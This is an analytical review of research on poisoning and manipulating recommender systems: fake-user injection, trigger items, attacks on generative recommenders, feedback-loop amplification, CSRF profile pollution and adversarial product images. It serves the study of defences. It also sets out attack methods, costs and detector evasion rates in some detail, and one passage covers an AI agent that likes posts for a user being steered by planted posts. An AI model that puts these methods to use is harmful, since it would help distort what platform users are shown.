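These increases are large relative to a small starting point. In MovieLens-100K, the average film appears on about 0.6% of lists, because each list has ten places for 1,682 films. The attack raises a random film from less than half that average to about two and a half times it. The 47 fake users put the film on the lists of about 12 more genuine users.

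The table also suggests that carefully designing the fake users' profiles usually adds little. On Last.fm, fake users with random fillers reached 2.16%, close to the optimised attack's 2.43%, so most of the gain came from having many accounts click on the target. The exception is unpopular films in MovieLens-100K, where the optimised profiles did about six times as well as any others. When a further test removed the rule that every fake user must click on the target, the older attacks had no visible effect on MovieLens-100K, but the optimised profiles still raised the hit ratio to 0.64%.

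An attacker would rarely have all the data. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio fell from 0.99% to 0.92%. It was 0.91% when the attacker had all the ratings of 30% of the users. They also changed the number of layers in the victim model without telling the attacker. On MovieLens-100K with 5% fake users, the hit ratio hardly changed for random films but fell from 2.06% to 1.41% for unpopular ones. This is an easy test of transfer, because the victim model was still a NeuMF.

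They then run a detector before training, again on MovieLens-100K. It computes several statistics for each user, such as how far the user's ratings lie from each film's average, and a classifier uses them to identify suspicious accounts. A second step looks for films that received an unusual number of top ratings from these accounts. The test favours the defender because the classifier learned from 300 labelled fake profiles made by the same attack it had to detect.

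The detector missed less than 6% of the fake users in the older attacks and wrongly removed at most 0.5% of genuine users. When tested on the optimised attack, it missed between 23% and 38% of the fake users and removed about 13% of the genuine ones. With 5% fake users, the optimised attack still raised the hit ratio from 0.25% to 0.67% despite the detector, though this was less than half of the ratio it reached without one. With 0.5% or 1% fake users, its hit ratio was about 0.3%, no better than that of the older attacks. The detector also depends on star ratings. On data such as Last.fm's, where every interaction is a 1, all of its statistics would be zero, so we can learn little from this experiment about platforms that train mainly on clicks and views.

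### IndirectAD and the number of accounts

The poisoning ratio measures the size of an attack as a share of the data, usually as the number of fake users divided by the number of genuine users. On a platform with a million genuine users, a ratio of 1% means 10,000 fake accounts. Mao and colleagues set out to show that 0.05%, or 500 accounts, can be enough.

Their method adds a trigger item, which corresponds to item A in the similarity example. Moving an unfamiliar target directly towards a group's taste takes many fake users, so the attacker picks an item that the group is already inclined to like, promotes it, and has the fake users interact with it and the target together. Mao and colleagues choose the trigger by testing on a surrogate how far one small optimisation step can promote each candidate. They then optimise the fake profiles for both items at once. Choosing a trigger that already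 ranked high with the group worked about half as well, with a hit ratio of 0.53% compared with 1.14% for their method in the same setting.

The surrogate, a form of matrix factorisation called WRMF, was trained on only half of the data. The victim models, another WRMF and two neural networks called ItemAE and Mult-VAE, were trained on all of it. On a set of Amazon book reviews with 21,965 users, the attacker tried to reach a cluster of readers with similar habits. An earlier injection attack left the target's top-20 hit ratio at zero on WRMF. IndirectAD raised it to 1.14% with ten fake users (0.1% of the users in the attacker's half of the data) and to 0.38% with five (0.05%). With five fake users, the hit ratio was 0.10% on ItemAE and 0.48% on Mult-VAE.

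A hit ratio of 0.38% represents very few people. The percentages for the book data in the main comparison are all multiples of 0.0952, which would fit a group of about 1,050 readers. If the group was that size, five fake accounts reached four real readers and ten reached twelve. The trigger works best when the target users share a taste. When the attacker targeted a randomly chosen third of all users, five accounts achieved a hit ratio of only 0.012% on WRMF, or about one user in 8,500, but 0.33% on Mult-VAE.

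The MovieLens-1M results are weak evidence that such small attacks work. A ratio of 0.05% meant a single fake user, and the hit ratio on WRMF rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. But the unattacked model scored 5.36% in the comparison for the 0.1% ratio, though it should have been the same model in both comparisons. Chance variation between runs is therefore larger than the supposed effect.

The shared trigger also helps reveal the fake profiles. Mao and colleagues scored each profile for unusual pairs of items, and in 72% of comparisons a fake profile got a more suspicious score than a genuine one, where guessing would give 50%. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, this fell to 61%, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. A published detector from 2015 never got above 22%. Reversing its ranking would make it right at least 78% of the time, so the fake profiles did differ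 from genuine ones, but in the opposite direction from what the detector's designers expected.

### Sharpness-aware poisoning and unknown models

An attacker who designs profiles against one surrogate model may exploit quirks that other models don't share. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this by running RevAdv, an earlier method, on MovieLens-1M with WRMF as the surrogate. RevAdv raised the hit ratio by 32% when the victim was also WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% on three other models.

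Their remedy is to design the profiles for a whole neighbourhood of models around the surrogate. If $R^f$ is the fake data and $\theta^*$ the surrogate's parameters after training on genuine and fake data together, the attacker solves

$$\min_{R^f}\; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta^{*} + \Delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is small when the targets score highly. The inner step looks for the small change $\Delta$ to the parameters that hurts the attack most, and the outer step improves the fake data against that changed model. "Sharpness" refers to how steeply the attack's success falls away as the parameters move. The extra step adds little computing time and can be combined with existing methods.

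The experiments used three public datasets and five victim models, with the number of fake users set to 1% of the number of genuine users. Each attack targeted five items, and a hit meant that at least one of them appeared in a user's top 20 recommendations. On MovieLens-1M, with RevAdv as the base method, gains were largest on victim models unlike the surrogate.

| Victim model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the sharpness step | Gain over RevAdv |
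|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 5% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 31% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 15% |

BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank clicked items above unclicked ones, and the last three models are neural networks that work on the graph of users and items. Xie and colleagues report a 48% improvement on BPR, but that figure is correct only relative to the unattacked model. The sharpness step itself contributed 30%.

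They also offer a proof that the method limits how badly an attack can fail on an unknown model, but it assumes that the unknown model's parameters lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. This is hard to accept, because two models can behave identically even when their parameters are far apart. For example, rotating all the embeddings of a matrix factorisation model by the same angle can change the parameters a lot, but it leaves every inner product, and so every recommendation, unchanged. The measured results are better evidence than the theorem, although all five victim models use embeddings and were trained on the same data.

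A few fake users can easily bring an obscure item close to one chosen item, as in the similarity example, but getting it into the top 20 for users in general is much harder because it has to overtake nearly the whole catalogue. Xie and colleagues report that unpopular items are harder to promote than popular ones. On WRMF, their attack raised the hit ratio for popular targets from 8.71% to 12.24%, and for unpopular targets only from 0.26% to 0.53%. The relative gain was nevertheless larger for unpopular targets, whose hit ratio doubled, than for popular ones, whose hit ratio rose by about two fifths.

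### AlignPoison and generative recommenders

Zhang and colleagues studied how easily false histories could train a generative recommender to follow one particular item with another. This kind of recommender generates the next item's identifier. Their poisoning ratio is the share of false histories in the training data, not the share of fake users.

They first compared two crude attacks at a ratio of 1%. In one, each false history consisted of random items followed by the target. In the other, the attacker inserted a popular trigger item just before the target. They then gave the clean and poisoned models test histories ending in the trigger and measured how many percentage points more often the poisoned model put the target in its top ten.

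| Data | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, industrial and scientific products | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Amazon, office products | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| MicroLens, short videos | 1.3 | 9.8 |

Adding the target to the training data achieved almost nothing when it followed a different random item each time, because the model had no pattern to learn. The other attack added the target equally often, but always after the same trigger. This created a very clear pattern, even though each trigger also appears hundreds or thousands of times in genuine histories, followed by other items. The targets came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue, so the model had little other data about them.

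The full method, AlignPoison, also chooses the items that come before the trigger. It favours items that the recommender often returns and that already lead the recommender to rank the trigger highly, assuming that such histories resemble those of many real users. At 1%, this raised the lift to 52.4 points on industrial products and 23.0 on short videos, but the lift on office products was 33.9, hardly more than with random items. At 0.5%, AlignPoison clearly led on all three datasets. In one test history at this ratio, a shopper had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and the trigger, a digital caliper. The clean model did not list one metal clamp among its first 50 suggestions, while the poisoned model listed it first.

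The 43-point lift is not directly comparable with the 1% or 2% of the earlier studies, because Zhang and colleagues cut every test history so that it ended with the trigger. Their figure doesn't measure how many users have just clicked on the trigger at a given moment. If 1% of users had, a lift of 43 points would reach 0.43% of all users. This may still be worth more to a seller than a small lift across all users, because the people it reaches have just shown an interest in something related. The platform would also have trouble noticing the manipulation, since recommendations for histories without a trigger stayed about as accurate as before on the two Amazon datasets and got only slightly worse on MicroLens.

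To use the method, the attacker must query the recommender with invented histories. On MicroLens, about 100 queries worked nearly as well as an unlimited number. Some business services may accept invented histories, but a consumer app generally shows recommendations only for an account's real history, so the attacker would have to build up each history by using the app. For detection, Zhang and colleagues relied on the same 2015 detector that had failed on IndirectAD. When set to flag 1% of genuine users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, about the same share as flagging accounts at random would catch.

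### Whether the results carry over to real platforms

All of these experiments used public datasets with at most about 53,000 users. The attacker usually knew much of the data, and none of the experiments included the fraud filters that a large company would use. Mao and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about industrial platforms, where an attacker must also get past registration limits, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity.

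The size of the data is the most important consideration. The next table converts the percentages that Xie and colleagues report for BPR, with RevAdv and the sharpness step, into numbers of people.

| Data | Items | Genuine users | Fake users | Users shown a target before | After | Extra users per fake user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 3,232 | 6,014 | 60 | 177 | 261 | 1.4 |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 14,007 | 13,149 | 131 | 191 | 249 | 0.4 |
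| Amazon books | 91,599 | 52,643 | 526 | 61 | 74 | 0.02 |

The ratio is the same in each row, but the return on each fake account falls by a factor of about 60 between the smallest catalogue and the largest. This suggests that an attack promoting an item to everyone gets much less efficient as the catalogue grows, although three datasets that also differ in other ways can't establish a general rule. The catalogues of real platforms are thousands of times larger than the largest one here.

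This objection applies only partly to attacks on a narrow audience. The similarity example showed that the number of accounts needed can depend on the items near the target, not on the whole platform, and both IndirectAD and AlignPoison worked best when the attacker targeted a particular group or context. A seller of specialist tools may therefore have a better chance of success than someone who wants a video in every feed. But none of the published experiments discussed here tests this on a catalogue of millions of items.

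The assumption that an attacker knows the training data is easier to meet on some services than on others. Ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, as Huang and colleagues point out, and their attack lost little effectiveness when it had only 30% of the data. But that 30% was a random sample of the victim's own training data. A short-video app doesn't publish who watched what, and a surrogate trained on another service's data might resemble the real model only loosely. Mao and colleagues expect the attack to transfer less well in that case but did not test it.

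The fraud detectors in these studies are academic, and the one that two of the studies share is more than ten years old. Their failures don't show that a company's filters would fail, since a company also has device records, payment details and the timing of each click. But the purchases by the NATO centre in Riga showed that much bought engagement stays visible on large platforms for weeks, so production filters also miss a lot. Nobody outside the platforms knows how much of that engagement is used for training.

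The cost of accounts alone is a poor argument against feasibility. On an app with 400 million daily users, such as Kuaishou, fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users would number 200,000. At the average price of a TikTok verification, they would cost about $22,000, not counting failed attempts, and raising the share to 1% would bring the cost to $440,000. Making that many accounts behave like separate people for long enough to affect the model would probably cost more, but none of the four studies estimates that expense.

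The experiments may also understate the danger in some respects. They train the victim model only once, whereas on a real platform people who see the target may click on it and so add genuine interactions to the next round of training. They also measure only the attacks that researchers have thought of so far, so they don't prove a limit on what an attack of a given size could do. Researchers have tried some attacks on live services as well. Yang, Gong and Cai reported in 2017 that they had injected false joint visits on YouTube, eBay, Amazon and Yelp.

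## What the training loop does to a manipulation over time

A week after an attack on a live platform, the target item may have many more viewers than it had at first, or none. The outcome depends on amplification, dilution and adaptation.

In amplification, fake interactions get the target recommended more, genuine users then interact with it, and their interactions train the next model. In dilution, later genuine data outweigh the fake data. In adaptation, the attacker watches the recommendations and adjusts what the fake accounts do. An outside observer can easily mistake one for another. If the target is still being recommended after a month, it may have found a real audience, or the attacker may have kept buying clicks.

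### A simple model of amplification

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each extra exposure in one period, such as the time between two training runs, produces $g$ extra exposures in the next. If an attacker's push produces $E_0$ extra exposures and the attacker then stops, the total is

$$E_0 + gE_0 + g^2E_0 + \dots = \frac{E_0}{1-g} \qquad (g < 1).$$

A push of 1,000 exposures yields 1,250 in total if $g$ is 0.2 and 2,500 if $g$ is 0.6. In both cases the effect dies out, and even at 0.6 only six extra exposures occur in the tenth period after the push. If $g$ is 1.05, the effect grows without further effort, to about 1,600 extra exposures in the tenth period and 11,500 in the fiftieth. This growth has to end, because the audience is finite and most people don't need to see the same video twice. As the target runs out of new viewers, $g$ falls below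 1.

The total is very sensitive to $g$ when $g$ is close to 1. It is 10,000 exposures at $g = 0.90$ and 20,000 at $g = 0.95$, so even a platform that could measure $g$ fairly well might misjudge the total by a factor of two.

We can write $g$ as the share of people who click when they see the target times the number of further exposures that each click produces in the next period. If 5% click and each click produces 12 exposures, $g$ is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. If 2% click, $g$ is 0.24. At 12 exposures per click, the manipulation would sustain itself only if more than about 8.3% clicked.

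### What sets the gain

The click rate depends on the item's real appeal. Suppose fake clicks have led a model to expect that 5% of viewers will click on a video, but only 1% do. If the video is shown to a thousand people, 990 will ignore it. Monolith uses ignored recommendations as negative examples, so retraining lowers the model's estimate and the video loses exposure. NeuMF has no such correction, because He and colleagues trained it on randomly drawn negatives, which the user may never have seen. Experiments that train a model this way may therefore overstate how long an unappealing target would keep being recommended on a platform that records which items it showed to each user.

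Appeal here means only that people want to click. A misleading title can give a bad video a high click rate, at least on a platform that does not also train on watch time.

An item's position in the list also affects whether users choose it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) assumes that an item in place $n$ has a pull of $n^{-0.8}$, which approximates observed click rates. An item in tenth place therefore has 16% of the pull it would have in first place. The simulated users choose the item with the highest product of pull and visible appeal, so an item can be chosen over one placed above it. For example, an item in fourth place with an appeal of 0.7 scores $4^{-0.8} \times 0.7$, or 0.23, and beats an item in first place with an appeal of 0.2, which scores 0.2.

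How heavily the system weights recent data affects how many exposures each click produces. If yesterday's clicks count for much more than last month's, a burst of genuine clicks moves the target up quickly, which raises $g$. But the attacker's own clicks also lose weight sooner. Heavy weighting of recent data therefore favours items that attract real viewers immediately over those that depend on the original fake clicks.

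How often the model retrains mainly affects how quickly a manipulation plays out. With $g$ at 0.6, more than 99% of all the exposures occur in the first ten periods, counting the push itself. Ten periods last five hours if the model retrains every half hour and ten days if it retrains daily, so a platform that retrains every half hour has much less time to notice. However, $g$ would probably differ between the two cases, because fewer people see and click on an item in half an hour than in a day, and if someone buys a product three days after seeing it, the purchase comes too late for the next half-hourly update.

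### How later data dilute a manipulation

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the effect of poisoned data may fade as a system gathers more data and updates its model. How fast it fades depends on which items the new data concern.

In the similarity example from the previous section, 50 fake users raised the target's similarity to item A to 0.20, just above the rival's 0.19. If the attacker then stops, A and the rival keep growing at the same rate, and the target gains no users, the rival overtakes the target again once the audiences of A and the rival have grown by about 20%. When both audiences have doubled, the target's similarity is down to 0.15, while the rival's is still 0.19.

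Amplification delays the rival's return. If 30 genuine users of A click on the target while it appears beside A, its similarity to A rises to 0.26, and the audiences of A and the rival must then both double before the rival regains its place.

A million new interactions with unrelated items would change nothing in this example. They would matter somewhat more in a neural recommender trained with random negatives, because a few of those negatives would be the target item. The size of a platform's daily data is not a good measure of dilution in either case. An obscure item in a little-used part of the catalogue may get so few genuine interactions that the fake ones remain most of the evidence about it for a long time.

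Some platforms train only on a recent window of data. If the window is 30 days, the fake clicks drop out on day 31. A model that starts each update from its previous parameters, as Netflix's does in its daily updates, may still retain some of their effect. More importantly, the clicks that genuine users made because of the manipulation are newer than the fake ones, so they stay in the window longer. They also remain after a rollback that deletes only the fake accounts' activity.

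These later clicks are hard to classify because real people made them, and some of those people liked what they found. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, points out that a loop that amplifies popularity can be useful, since it may bring a good item to more people. It is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

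### Feedback loops without an attacker

Researchers have studied the training loop without an attacker for years, mostly in simulation. Their work shows how far the loop can shift attention on its own.

Chaney and colleagues compared training a recommender once with training it repeatedly. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and tested six ways of recommending, including a random one and an ideal one that had access to each user's true tastes. In the first set-up, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the recommender trained once, and another 50 rounds followed. In the second, the recommender started training after ten rounds and trained in each of the remaining 90. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how many items the two had in common, compared with the same pair under the ideal recommender.

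After a single training run, the paired users' choices became slightly too alike, but this effect soon faded. Under repeated training, every recommender except the random one made their choices more alike than their tastes justified. This effect grew with each cycle, and users didn't like what they chose correspondingly more. The results of a single training run therefore didn't reliably predict those of repeated training, which is a good reason to be careful with attack experiments that stop after one run. However, the comparison is limited because the two set-ups also had different amounts of data before training began, and there were only 100 users.

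Tastes can change as well. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model one user whose interest in an item moves a little each time the item appears. A simple version of their model has the same form as the gain model above. If interest $\mu$ follows

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ are constants, it grows without limit when $1+k$ is greater than 1, unless it starts exactly at the point of balance.

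In one simulation, a recommender shows five items at a time. The probability of a click is the logistic function of the user's interest in the item, and for some items each click increases interest while each refusal reduces it. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest usually rises, which makes the next click more likely. Under every recommender except a random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items for which clicks raised interest fastest. For other items, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, so interest in them tends to return towards zero.

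If real people behave like this, $g$ could rise during an attack, because repeated exposure would make viewers more interested in the target. But the runaway growth comes largely from assuming that interest has no upper limit and that the size of each step never shrinks.

Jiang and colleagues also found that showing some items at random usually slowed the loop, but could speed it up by revealing the items in which interest was growing fastest. Continually adding items to the catalogue works better because it lets the platform cap how often any one item appears. Such a cap would also limit how long a paid manipulation could keep producing exposures.

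Newer simulations start from real data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening records of 366 Last.fm users. Simulated users take an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains on their choices at regular intervals. The researchers tested several recommenders, including NeuMF.

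Barlacchi and colleagues found that the loop often concentrated demand on popular items, though how much depended on the recommender and on whether people were shopping or listening to music. Each person's own choices became less varied over time under every recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which also draws on Amazon purchases, had found that the loop broadened individual purchases while concentrating demand overall. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute such findings to comparing the final results of simulations with different adoption rates. Heavier use of recommendations can start people off with more varied choices, but those choices still become less varied as the loop continues.

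Both studies support the idea that a loop can enlarge an early lead. However, part of this effect is built into the model of Barlacchi and colleagues. When its users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are the most popular ones on the platform, so popular items have an advantage even without the recommender. None of these simulations includes fake users, either. Unlike an item that became popular because people liked it, a target that rose on fake clicks may not be able to attract real ones.

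### How people respond to false popularity

Experiments on people come closer to this last question, because researchers have deliberately shown participants false popularity and watched what happened.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to and download unknown songs. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false information also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. So such a distortion reduces activity on a platform even if the manipulated songs gain.

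An earlier experiment in the same kind of market, *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, let 14,341 participants download songs with or without knowing what others had chosen. Stronger influence from other people's choices made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Here too, the best songs rarely did poorly.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) tested the effect of false votes on a working news-discussion site. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers changed ratings at random to separate the effect of a false vote from the quality of the comment. False up-votes made later readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. False down-votes had no such lasting effect, because readers corrected them.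 *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the researchers, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on where it started.

The 32% is a relative increase. If one reader in 20 would otherwise up-vote a comment, about one in 15 would do so after a false up-vote. Nobody has shown that clicks on recommended items respond as strongly, but if they did, the 5% click rate in the gain model would rise to 6.6%, raising $g$ from 0.6 to 0.79 and the total from 2,500 exposures to about 4,800.

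Genuine taste therefore helped the best songs recover and cancelled false down-votes, but most songs kept their false popularity and false up-votes accumulated. According to *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a correction can happen if enough people ignore popularity and choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which persuades others to choose it, until it takes the lead.

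This correction depends on people being able to find the better option. In the music market, they could reach every song. A recommender shows each person only a few items out of millions, and even someone with independent taste can't choose an item they never see. Correction may therefore be weaker on a recommender than in these experiments. On the other hand, the song experiment distorted a whole market, while an attacker usually promotes one or a few items and the items around them keep their true counts.

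Manipulation can also get around data filters through visible popularity. If a platform excludes bought likes from training but still displays them, they may persuade genuine users to like the post. Those users' likes come from established accounts with normal histories, so the platform has no obvious reason to exclude them.

### Attackers who watch and adjust

An attacker who can keep pushing doesn't need a $g$ above 1. A push worth 1,000 exposures in every period settles at $1{,}000/(1-g)$ extra exposures per period, which is 2,500 if $g$ is 0.6. If $g$ is 0.2, holding that level takes a push twice as large. The attacker can also watch the recommendations to learn which targets and filler items yield the most extra exposure for the effort, and drop the rest.

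PoisonRec, a method from 2020, automated this search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program tried sequences of fake clicks, checked how often the recommender then showed the target, and favoured the sequences that worked. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) argued that learning directly from a live system is impractical, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of feedback, but an attacker can't make a platform retrain on demand and platforms usually limit how often anyone can query them. If each trial had to wait for a new model, 1,000 trials would take three weeks on a platform that retrained every half hour and almost three years on one that retrained daily. The paper proposed LOKI, which is trained on a simulator made of several recommendation models and relies on what it learns there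 also working on the real one.

More recent work again uses feedback from the target system. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker works over several rounds and sees only the lists that the recommender shows to the fake accounts. This is realistic, but it gives the attacker imperfect information, because each list is personalised to a fake account's invented history and may differ from what other users see. Early mistakes also stay in the data, and the attack is evaluated with the fake interactions from every round included.

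These rounds of attack do not amount to a full training loop. The attack's formal definition adds the fake accounts' interactions to a fixed set of genuine ones, so it does not include genuine users who see the target and then click on it or ignore it. Success after ten such rounds would be evidence of adaptation, but it could not show amplification or dilution.

### Poisoning across several rounds of training

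Wang and colleagues surveyed 48 papers about poisoning attacks on recommenders and 46 about defences. They concluded that research had concentrated on immediate effects and called for studies of what happens as a system keeps learning. They conjectured that dilution would occur in the long run, but had no measurements to support this.

Research has changed little since then. *SemanticShield* (2025), a detection method, models an attack as one training run on genuine and fake data together. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) measures success by comparing the target's score or rank before and after the attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a broader survey, still lists the gradual poisoning of models over many learning cycles as a subject for future research and describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional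 poisoning. For language models, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) already treats persistence as a separate property of an attack, including whether the effect survives further training.

Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, come nearest to following a single push through many rounds. In their simulation, an AI agent manages a person's social media account and likes posts on that person's behalf. The recommender scores each post by its similarity to the user's profile, multiplied by a factor that grows with its similarity to the last five posts the agent liked:

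$$\text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(\text{post, user}) \times \big(1 + \text{average } \mathrm{sim}(\text{post, liked posts})\big).$$

The attacker adds posts once, before the simulation begins, and never changes them. The posts are arranged in five stages, from those that suit the user's profile very well to those that suit it badly. The agent likes some posts from the first stage, which raises the scores of similar posts in the second, and so on through the fifth.

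Suppose an ordinary post needs a similarity of 0.80 to the user to be among the top 100, from which the system draws ten at random for the feed. An attacker's post from the last stage has a similarity of only 0.68, so at first it can't reach the feed. Once the agent's last five likes have all gone to nearly identical posts, the factor is close to 2 and the attacker's post scores about 1.36. This puts it ahead of the ordinary post, which scores about 1.24 if its similarity to the liked posts is 0.54, as the researchers' theory implies. The chain can't keep moving to lower similarities forever, because even with a factor of 2, a post with a similarity below about 0.59 would still score below the ordinary one.

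Xing and colleagues ran the simulation for 400 rounds with 50 user profiles and 2,000 ordinary posts. They report that the system later selected attackers' posts that were too dissimilar from the user to have qualified without the likes. The loop clearly amplified a one-time push, but the setting was narrow. The simulation handles one user at a time, the attacker knows that user's biography, and the user is a language model whose likes may not resemble a person's. The recommender's parameters also never change. The loop runs only through the user's own list of likes, so other people's recommendations stay the same.

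There seem to be few or no studies that inject fake interactions, let genuine users respond to the poisoned model, and retrain it several times on their responses. Such a study could build on the simulation code published by Barlacchi and colleagues, which already includes retraining and users who only sometimes follow recommendations. A researcher could add fake users, remove them after a few rounds, and track the target's hit ratio until it matched that of a run without an attack. The test would need both appealing and unappealing targets, with separate results for each, because an average over the two could hide the few targets whose hit ratio keeps rising after the attacker has stopped.

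## Attacks on the serving stage, and how their risk compares

An outsider can also change what people see without touching the model's parameters. A recommender computes each score from its parameters and from the inputs to the request, mainly the user's history and the content of each item:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = f_{\theta}(h_u,\, c_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $h_u$ for the user's recorded history and $c_i$ for the item's image and text. Data poisoning changes $\theta$, while a serving-stage attack changes $h_u$ or $c_i$. Even a model trained entirely on genuine data may therefore return what the attacker wants.

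### Polluting one user's history

Profile pollution adds false actions to a real user's history to change the recommendations that user gets. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) did this on YouTube, Google search and Amazon with cross-site request forgery. When a victim who is logged in to YouTube visits a web page that the attacker controls, hidden code on the page makes the victim's browser request a YouTube address. The browser sends the victim's login along with the request, so YouTube records the action as the victim's own and the attacker doesn't need the password.

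YouTube logged a viewing through two requests, one when the video started and one to report that the user had watched for a long time. It recommended videos that other people tended to watch along with those in the user's history. To promote a target video, the attacker first used a new account to find "seed" videos that led YouTube to recommend it, then forged both requests for each seed. If a seed also brought up videos the attacker didn't want, the attacker forged only the first request for those unwanted videos. YouTube then stopped recommending them because it treated them as already watched, but it didn't count them as videos the user had enjoyed.

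Xing and colleagues picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 target videos from each to new accounts. When they opened 114 test videos with these accounts, target videos filled both personalised places beside every one. Established accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a target video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch.

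The Google experiments measured how long such an attack lasts. Google personalized results using both a user's last few searches and their whole search history. Forging one to three recent searches improved the position of 729 out of 2,136 web pages, where lower-placed pages counted only if they reached the first page of results. This effect ended after four more searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. Manipulating results through the long-term history was much harder. Xing and colleagues forged 25 searches at a time and tried up to 25 different sets for each page. Of the pages already in the first ten results, only 17% moved up and kept their new position through 20 unrelated searches, and fewer than 1% of lower-placed pages reached the first ten. But the promotions that succeeded usually lasted, with 72 of 100 such pages keeping their improved position after 60 more searches.

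On Amazon, the attack got about 78% of best-selling products onto the victim's home page and worked less well for unpopular ones. These figures describe the three services as they were in 2013, and Xing and colleagues thought each service could stop the attack fairly easily. A site can refuse any request that lacks a token issued by its own pages, since another site can't forge the token. But the company can then no longer collect people's behaviour on other sites.

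Huang and colleagues argue that profile pollution is a limited threat. It relies on forged requests, so it's hard to carry out on a large scale, and it doesn't work on recommenders that start from an item instead of a user, because an item has no browser through which to forge a history.

### Altering an item's image

Some shops rank a new item by its picture until people start to click on it. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested whether a seller could exploit this. They used public data on 34,244 users of Amazon's menswear section and 33,864 users of Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site. They kept 1,000 items from each site out of training to serve as new items. For each user, an ordinary recommender chose 1,000 candidates, the researchers added one of the new items, and a second model that uses images ranked them all.

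They tried attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An insider knows every user's embedding and changes the picture's pixels to raise the item's predicted scores across all users. An expert knows only which neural network turns pictures into features, and picks a popular product as a "hook". If $X_i$ is the item's picture, $\Phi$ the network and $\delta$ the change to the pixels, the expert solves

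$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\Phi(X_i+\delta) - \Phi(X_{\mathrm{hook}})\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

so that the model places the new item near the popular one. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change to any pixel. It was 32 in the main experiments, on a scale from 0 to 255. A third attacker has no technical knowledge and simply pastes a photo of the hook, such as a pair of Levi's jeans, beside the shoes for sale, with a caption about matching them.

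The table gives the average share of users who had the new item in their top five. AlexRank compares an item's picture with pictures of items the user has interacted with. VBPR adds image features to matrix factorisation, and DVBPR trains its image network together with the recommender.

| Data and model | Original picture | Insider | Expert | Pasted photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.11% | 82.96% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
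| Amazon, VBPR | 0.17% | 26.78% | 1.50% | 0.27% |
| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.10% | 72.11% | 6.46% | 1.81% |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.03% | 93.99% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.22% | 7.83% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.11% | 27.11% | 3.84% | 0.05% |

Liu and Larson present the insider attack as an upper limit, since few sellers could obtain the user embeddings. The expert results for DVBPR also assume an attacker with privileged access, because the platform trains that model's image network itself. VBPR uses an image network that anyone can download, so the expert attack on VBPR is the fairest guide to what a skilled outsider could do. On Amazon, that attack showed the average new item to about 514 users instead of 58. The pasted photo raised an item's exposure with all three models on Amazon but with only one on Tradesy, where the hook item, a grey coat, ranked rather low.

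Liu and Larson say the attacks don't depend on highly noticeable changes to the picture. That is true of the insider attack on AlexRank, which reached 79% with changes of at most 4 per pixel. It is much less true of the expert attack on DVBPR, which, in a smaller test with 100 Amazon items, reached 5.5% at the full strength of 32 but only 0.2% at a strength of 4.

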